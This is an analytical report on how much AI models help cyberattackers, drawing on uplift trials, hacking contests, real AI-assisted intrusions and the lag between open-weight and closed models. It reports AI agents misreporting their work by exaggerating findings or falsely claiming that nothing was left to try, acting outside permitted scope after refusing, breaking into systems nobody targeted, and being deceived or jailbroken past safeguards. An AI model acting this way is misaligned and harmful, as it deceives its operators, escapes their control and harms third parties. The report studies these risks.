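GLM-5.3 produced its 157 exploits inside a scaffold that experts built and ran, so the result is little evidence of what a novice, or a professional with a day to spare, could do with the same model. To measure that, researchers must give the model to some people, withhold it from similar people, and set both groups the same attack. The difference in their success is the uplift. Few teams have run such a trial for hacking, and models have improved so quickly that RAND, an American non-profit research institute, superseded its own trial with a second study four weeks later.

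### RAND's trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people were given eight hours to attempt hacking challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. Those with access used the models as chatbots, asking for advice and then acting on it themselves.

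The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. On the easiest chain, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without a model. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

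That is different from showing that the models didn't help. A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that 78 of the participants were novices, split evenly between the groups, and that 20% finished without a model and 38% with one. (RAND's summary gives only the 18-point difference, so the other numbers are invented.) The margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 39 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 39) ≈ 0.20

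The true effect could then be anything from a slight harm to a gain of 38 points.

Another problem with the harder chains is that if nobody can manage one stage, help with the others barely changes the completion rate. There is some sign that this happened, since novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model mostly gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on, and did less to improve their work throughout. A gain like that could bring more people into hacking even if few of them completed an attack.

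Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with a model, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't statistically significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If the model enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make the model look less helpful than it was.

Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of the assisted group, needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial is a fair test of what a member of the public could get from a closed model in 2025, but it probably understates what the same model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

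### From advice to action

In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code is an agent, so it runs commands, reads the output and decides what to try next, whereas a chatbot suggests a command and waits for the user to run it.

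It solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve. Model fees for the whole set were less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They may well be right, but they didn't test this with novices in the second study. The people typing the prompts knew that every challenge had a solution and knew what success would look like. A beginner might not notice that a process had hung, or might believe the agent when it wrongly reported success.

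The targets also contained weaknesses, and no defender was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. In one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. RAND presents this as a warning to organisations that clean up only partly after a break-in, but it also means that at least one run had a head start.

The models were newer than those in the trial, and they could now act. A university hacking contest gives a better idea of how much each change mattered. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 contestants in a 24-hour event with 17 new puzzles. The contestants could use a chat assistant running three Claude models. During the contest, the researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same puzzles, using the same models.

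The best agent, a commercial security product running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in fees. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The contestants had access to the same models, so the information in the models can't explain why most teams scored lower.

The chat logs suggest an explanation. Contestants most often pasted in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". They typically ran the assistant's commands and replied with the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. After reviewing some of the logs, the puzzle writer thought these contestants were essentially serving as an interface between the assistant and the computer. An agent runs the commands and reads the output itself, which is faster than relaying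 them through a person.

Contestants with more AI experience got much more out of the assistant, succeeding in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. The inexperienced users also received 91% of the refusals, sometimes because they asked outright for things like a target's social security number. Many contestants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI still scored well. These figures rest on what a few dozen people reported about their own experience, but they fit the disappointing results of RAND's trial. Novices with a chatbot need to know what to ask and what to report back when something fails.

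An agent also needs a capable model. When the best agent in the contest ran on the weaker Haiku 3.5 instead of Sonnet 4.5, its score fell from 4,900 to 1,100, so the ability to act can't account for all of RAND's second result. Tang and colleagues also gave the agents up to three attempts at each puzzle. The second-place score belongs to the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, so a typical combination did less well.

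### Penetration testers with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in Shenzhen that combined human operators with an agent. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched the testers in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one in each pair to receive Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They picked this cheap Chinese model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work with refusals. None of the testers was a beginner, and 13 of the 20 in each group had done sustained or extensive work in the field.

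Each tester had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated company network. Outsiders could reach only an outer zone, and three internal networks lay behind a firewall. The testers received one address and a statement of what they were allowed to attack. The researchers checked every reported finding against the recorded evidence, and security experts scored it from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to 8, for complete control of a target. The researchers also ran the agent once without human guidance.

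| Result | Testers with the model | Testers without it | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Best score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Produced a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The assisted tester had both the higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about four times in 10,000. Most of the gap in scores came from serious findings. Assisted testers averaged 9.4 of these, and unassisted testers averaged 4.1. Model fees equaled about 5% of the roughly $150 that each tester received.

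Reaching the internal machines matters more to an attacker than the score. The model raised testers' chance of reaching them from 15% to 65%. Those who got inside compromised an average of 7.8 targets with the model and 8.0 without it, so the model helped mostly by getting more people through the firewall. It may also have helped them once inside. The three unassisted testers who got in were probably among the best in their group, yet the 13 assisted testers, a more mixed set, did about as well.

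In its single run, the model alone found more than the average assisted tester but never got inside. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models can achieve together what neither easily achieves alone, but one failed run is weak evidence for that. Seven of the 20 assisted testers also failed to get inside, so a model that did exactly as well alone as with a tester would still fail a single run about 35% of the time.

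The recordings are better evidence that people contributed something. The unassisted agent kept working on one website in the outer zone, where it found many flaws but no way through. One tester's agent started on the same site and stalled, so the tester sent it to a different application, which led into the internal network. Another tester's agent reported that it had tried every route, but it got in after the tester told it to keep looking. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

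The testers did not need to write an exploit for any of this. Of their 1,131 interventions, almost half told the agent what to do next, and only 40 corrected an error. They mainly decided where to spend time and when to disbelieve the agent's claim that nothing was left to try. Testers who intervened more also scored higher, but a successful attack involves more decisions, so success may have partly caused the interventions.

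The highest-scoring tester worked without the model. One score can't show whether the model would have helped that tester too, but other results suggest that it narrowed what people tried. Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who got inside entered through the same application. Two unassisted testers got in by exploiting the network's gateway, but no assisted tester did. Only one assisted tester had the model try it, by explicitly telling it to. The unassisted group also made 11 serious findings that the assisted group missed.

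Assisted testers had trouble controlling the agent. Their group had 505 actions outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 in the other group, although four people accounted for most of the 505. In one case the model refused to test networks outside the scope, then tested them later in the same run. Criminals have no permitted scope, but an agent that enters networks its operator didn't mean to attack gives defenders more chances to notice the attack.

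### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* is the largest comparison of people with and without AI assistance. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that didn't. The teams competed in the company's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, which set 36 challenges over 72 hours. Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions and sells training for security staff and AI agents, has an interest in the result.

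In the report's headline figure, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Much of that gap comes from teams that solved nothing. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one, assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

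The advantage also shrank among better teams:

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI-assisted teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The best of the 958 human-only teams solved all 36 challenges, and the best of the 120 assisted teams solved 32. The larger group would probably have the better top team even if the two groups were equally able on average. The top 5% of the assisted teams was only six teams, so the last row of the table is also uncertain.

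The main weakness of the comparison is that teams were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A team that brings a working agent to a contest may be more committed or better prepared than one that doesn't. Hack The Box's later report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, found agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams at its 2026 championship, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the performance. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought agents were the ones who least needed help.

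Sources also disagree about speed. Hack The Box reports that assisted teams were about 1.4 times as fast among all teams that solved a challenge, and about four times as fast among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* agrees about the top teams but says the assisted teams were marginally slower overall. Hack The Box used median times, and a few very slow assisted teams could make the assisted teams' average slower even though their median was faster.

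Weaker participants gained more in NeuroGrid, as they did in RAND's results (18 points against 5). But the experienced testers in Shenzhen also gained a great deal. The task may explain the difference. A model only saves time for an expert who can already solve a puzzle, but on a large network with an eight-hour limit, testers can use the time saved on one machine to attack the next.

### When the operator's skill still matters

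RAND's second study suggests that an operator needs little technical knowledge when the target is undefended and has weaknesses that the model can find. In Shenzhen, a cheap model still benefited from someone who could tell which lead was worth following. Practitioners report a similar need for human judgement. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Of the 159 who used language models for the work, only 9% relied mainly on a chat interface, but 87% still had to intervene in what the model did, usually at key decisions.

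The strongest models may no longer need that kind of help, at least in simulations. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

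The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, the models chose among routes through an unfamiliar network themselves, which the testers in Shenzhen did for DeepSeek. The two networks were different, so the results can't show how much of the testers' work a stronger model would replace.

Some targets remain too hard for a frontier model alone. The security-testing company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model may have to find a new flaw to succeed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". An expert who can solve problems at that level can still contribute something the model can't.

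The largest gap in the evidence is how much avoiding detection matters. RAND's machines had no active defenders, and testers in Shenzhen lost no points for being conspicuous. The AI Security Institute noted in its report on Mythos Preview's results on an earlier range that models weren't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. A skilled intruder's patience and restraint may matter far more against a real security team than in any of these tests.

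No one has run a proper trial of novices with agents either. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, reports that an agent made it easier for a beginner to get started, but this was a case study with no control group. The hacker Uren describes, who broke into at least 14 companies, used what Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, calls low-skill prompts. His case shows that someone using such prompts can succeed, but not how often others try and fail.

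These trials also make the wrong comparison for deciding whether to restrict a particular model. RAND, Hack The Box and the Shenzhen researchers all compared people who had a model with people who had none, not with people who had the next best model. The 50-point gain in Shenzhen came from a model that no American restriction would have taken away. A more useful trial would give every participant an agent, with half using a restricted model and half using the best open-weight model.

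Until someone runs it, the evidence suggests that how much a better model helps depends on the attacker's experience. Experienced people can make up for some of a cheaper model's weaknesses by redirecting it when it stalls, so they probably lose less when a frontier model is unavailable. Novices are less able to do this, so they have more to gain from a model that doesn't get stuck.

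## What did people contribute in real AI-assisted attacks?

In the trials of human attackers, the participants had permission and no defenders tried to remove them. Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret, because there is no control group and investigators see only the traces they find. But real attacks show which tasks attackers do themselves when they could give them to a model.

### A state-sponsored campaign

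In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

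The operators chose the targets, then approved a few important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

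These times leave out the preparation. The operators had built a scaffold that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and tracked progress over several days. It also connected Claude to tools for jobs such as scanning networks and cracking passwords. Nearly all of these tools were free and public, so most of the custom work went into joining them. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* makes the same point. The operators also had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains it to refuse to help with attacks.

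They also had to check Claude's results, which it often exaggerated. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. According to Irregular, the checking slowed the campaign down.

The 80–90% figure probably understates how much people contributed. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its own service, which wouldn't show work the operators did elsewhere. And however few hours the operators worked during the campaign, it might not have happened without the scaffold.

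### From custom scaffolds to public ones

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared GTG-1002 with other attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The researchers attributed its higher score to its scaffold.

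An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). However, the score reflects how worrying Anthropic judged each case to be, not whether the attack succeeded, and skill may have mattered more for success.

Attackers no longer have to build such a scaffold themselves. Several of the groups in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, used public agent frameworks that do much of what GTG-1002's scaffold did. As with Metasploit, experts built these frameworks and anyone can now run them, though the frameworks also need a capable model.

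Attackers can also put expertise into written instructions. In a case reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt, a set of agent instructions and prepared playbooks. The system stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed its own technical problems. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that condenses more than 85,000 real flaws collected by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to make a model read code more like an experienced researcher, but Google gives no figures on how well it works.

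Anthropic found that even with these frameworks, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

### Attackers with little skill

The attackers who gained most from AI may be those who could not have done the technical work themselves. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into and out of a network, across more than 55 countries in less than six weeks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells security services.

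The attacker logged in to firewalls that had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check, such as a code from a phone. This didn't require exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. From there, the attacker got into several organisations' internal networks and copied complete password databases.

AWS rated the attacker's technical ability as low to medium, based on attack plans, source code and notes the attacker had left on a server that anyone could read. The notes recorded repeated failures against targets that had installed fixes or closed unneeded connections. The attacker could run standard tools, but couldn't debug a failed exploit or improvise when the AI's plan didn't fit the target.

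AWS believes that an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team, but nobody can watch the same attacker work without AI to check this. Criminals were trying common passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed, so AI probably helped more with the next stage, when it wrote programs to process the stolen settings and planned routes through victims' networks.

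The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies was just as careless with his files. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from a compromised server. Uren notes that he had also edited his CV there, which revealed that he was a young man living in Addis Ababa. The models flagged only ten violations of their usage rules in those sessions, and none of these flags stopped him for long.

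OALABS judged his skill mainly from his instructions, which were often vague, and from how much the agents worked out for themselves. Vague instructions are an imperfect sign of low skill, because an expert might also give them if the agent didn't need more detail. But the logs show that the agents researched services, looked for flaws and wrote exploit code, so he didn't need those skills for these attacks, whether or not he had them.

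Help of this kind mostly increases an attacker's throughput. When the attacker in the AWS case met strong defences, they moved on to easier targets. Switching targets matters little to a criminal who will accept any victim, but a spy who wants a particular ministry's files can't switch.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Some attacks in 2026 had no human attacker. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

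Like Uren and The Grugq, Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) stresses the human failures behind the Hugging Face incident, including OpenAI's decision to reduce the models' safeguards. Experts interviewed in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) add that companies can do a lot with familiar measures, such as monitoring agents and limiting their permissions. But nobody chose the models' victims or approved their steps in the Hugging Face incident, whereas GTG-1002's operators had done both for Claude a year earlier.

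Attackers may not yet have had models that strong. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, up to August 2026. All the cyber cases it described involved less capable models.

### Which models do attackers use?

In most of the documented cases, attackers used closed models, whose developers can catch them:

| Case | Model | How investigators learned about it |
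|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| 600 firewalls | At least two commercial services | AWS found the attacker's files |
| 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | OALABS obtained the attacker's files |
| Criminals' exploit for an unknown flaw | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Google examined the exploit |
| Chinese group UNC6508 | An open-weight model | Google researched compromised cloud systems |

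These cases are a poor guide to what attackers use in general, because most of the evidence comes from companies watching their own services. A developer can search its records for suspicious requests to a closed model. Nobody keeps such records when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately. The effect on the apparent share of closed models can be large:

closed models' share of known cases = c·d / (c·d + (1 − c)·e)

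Here c is the true share of attackers who use closed models, d is the chance that investigators catch and report one of them, and e is the same chance for attackers who use open-weight models. Nobody knows the real values, but as an invented example, suppose that c is 20%, d is 20% and e is 2%. Closed models would then account for 71% of the known cases, even though only 20% of attackers use them.

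The files that AWS and OALABS examined are better evidence because finding them didn't depend on an AI company's monitoring. Both attackers had chosen closed models. But people who leave their plans on an exposed server may also care less who sees their requests.

More careful attackers can make their use of AI harder for AI companies to notice. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that the group UNC6508 installed an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud systems. The group used its victims' computing power and sent no requests to an AI company. Irregular also warns that attackers can divide their work among several developers' closed models, so that each developer sees only harmless-looking fragments.

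Sometimes investigators can't identify the model. Google found criminals planning to use an exploit that got around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Its analysts were highly confident that the criminals had used AI, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They didn't believe the model was Google's Gemini, but couldn't identify it.

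Many attackers want closed models enough to go to some trouble to get them. One activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. In another case described by Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

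This suggests that open-weight models don't offer everything an attacker could want, but attackers may also want stolen access because they can resell it or because someone else pays for the computing. Uren thinks the hacker of the 14 companies could easily have reached the same level of automation with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer. That is plausible for simple attacks, and researchers could test it by giving Qwen the hacker's recorded instructions and copies of similar systems to attack.

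### New attacks or faster ones?

In a joint statement in June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". According to Uren, they also said that AI was lowering the barriers for attackers and shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use.

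Companies' reports since then mostly agree. In September, Anthropic said that none of the attacks it had described depended on an entirely new technique. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) says Google reported in November that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks on real targets by itself. That is a considerable advance in automation, but it doesn't mean the attacks were of a new kind. Google also has a commercial interest in this claim, as its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside its own AI defences.

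Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 malicious actions in their study to existing entries in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques. However, they had selected accounts whose activity they could match to the catalogue, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. They also note that the catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself.

An attack would be new in kind if even a large team of experts with plenty of time could not have carried it out, or if it defeated precautions that work against such a team. The attack on 600 firewalls was not new by that standard, since stronger passwords and a second login check would have stopped it. The case of the European activist, who used Claude's help to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and take over at least four sites, is less obvious. Installing updates couldn't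 have protected the victims, because nobody had fixed the flaw, but human experts have always found such flaws too.

AI could eventually change what a familiar attack can do just by making it faster. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Human programmers can do the same, but they usually take long enough for defenders to benefit from each detection. If agents can always rewrite the malware before defenders update their products, this kind of detection will stop working. To find out whether that is happening, security companies would have to measure how long each version goes undetected and whether that time is growing.

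No attacker is known to have used the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, but an attack that did could be a clearer example. It might succeed against an organisation that had followed all the usual advice, because the fault would be in the mathematics its software relies on.

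## How long does restricting a model delay attackers?

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind their cryptographic discoveries, but other developers may eventually build models that can make the same discoveries. Such a restriction delays attackers until they can get an equivalent model without safeguards. The release of an equivalent open-weight model usually ends the delay, but a second closed model may not, because its developer can still control how people use it. Researchers therefore estimate the delay from the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability.

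### The lag in 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

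AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from its rival DeepSeek. Both models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen of these were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, while eight normally needed a specialist with at least ten years of it. The models also made ten runs at The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases:

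| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |

On the range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2 rather than DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2's figure is more useful here because attackers can pick whichever open-weight model is strongest.

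The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It tested them on only a few ranges, and it couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements AISI had ever seen, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar gains.

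Other measurements are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber ability about level with Opus 4.6's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability to test GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The two groups disagree about whether hacking lags more than other skills. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability and four in hacking, whereas Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months, shorter than the six to seven months Barry reports for cyber.

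A lag in months doesn't measure how much weaker the open-weight model is at a given moment. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of hard CTF tasks, while Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the best models from February, but frontier performance had risen sharply in April.

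### Kimi K3 and its successors

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. The British and American institutes tested it together within a week. The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the American models' average ExploitBench score, which Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

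| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed model succeeded seven times and was almost certainly better, because two equally good models would show a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

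The institutes called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The range had no defenders, and its designers had built a way through it.

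Later tests found K3 and its successors stronger. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests on a copy of K3 that the company ran itself. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. No publicly tested model had completed one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which uses real software and hardware. In October, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

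GLM-5.3 began to close the gap in exploit building that K3 had left open in July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model has strong abilities to build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had about five months earlier. The researchers got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but GLM-5.3 also scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

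The most recent test involves Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October and released as open weights in November. AISI reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with better security (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On one of them, a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Each successful run cost about $42 (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026).

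June to November is about five months, so AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Neither model solved Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run. Moonshot was already comparing K3.1 Pro with Astra in October. If the gap stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model of Astra's ability should appear by about May 2027.

### Why the lag differs by task

Open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. A model that is slightly less reliable at each step is much less likely to complete a task with many steps, and the same compounding may explain Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing. Irregular attributes the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to difficulty keeping a long operation coherent, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack. AISI's results fit this explanation. On The Last Ones,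 GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The estimated delay also depends on the choice of score. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so K3 could score 32% without finishing one exploit. That score makes it look nearly half as good as the American models, but none of its 41 attempts would have given an attacker control of the machine.

The delay also depends on the target. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 broke through the protections of all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on each browser. The team warns that the Chrome attacks might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model, but for now the delay is longer for attackers who need to break into Chrome.

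Developers can lengthen the lag on purpose. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. The model's results on exploits may therefore reflect Moonshot's caution more than what an open-weight developer can achieve. Someone with the weights and enough expertise might be able to train the skill back in.

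### How much do open-weight models owe to copying?

A developer can catch up by distillation, sending a closed model large numbers of requests and training its own model on the answers. In the small-model experiments, a student model came close to its teacher this way on narrow tasks. The Decoder reported an American accusation that Moonshot had done such copying, and suggested that distillation might explain why K3 trailed so far on exploits. This is plausible because a closed model's safeguards block many requests for exploits, so a rival that copies its answers would learn its general way of working but see few finished exploits.

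Moonshot explains its later progress differently, writing on the Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of subjects. Moonshot has an interest in taking the credit, but both accounts could be true. A model can learn the basics from a rival's answers and then improve through its own practice, as TU Wien's small model did.

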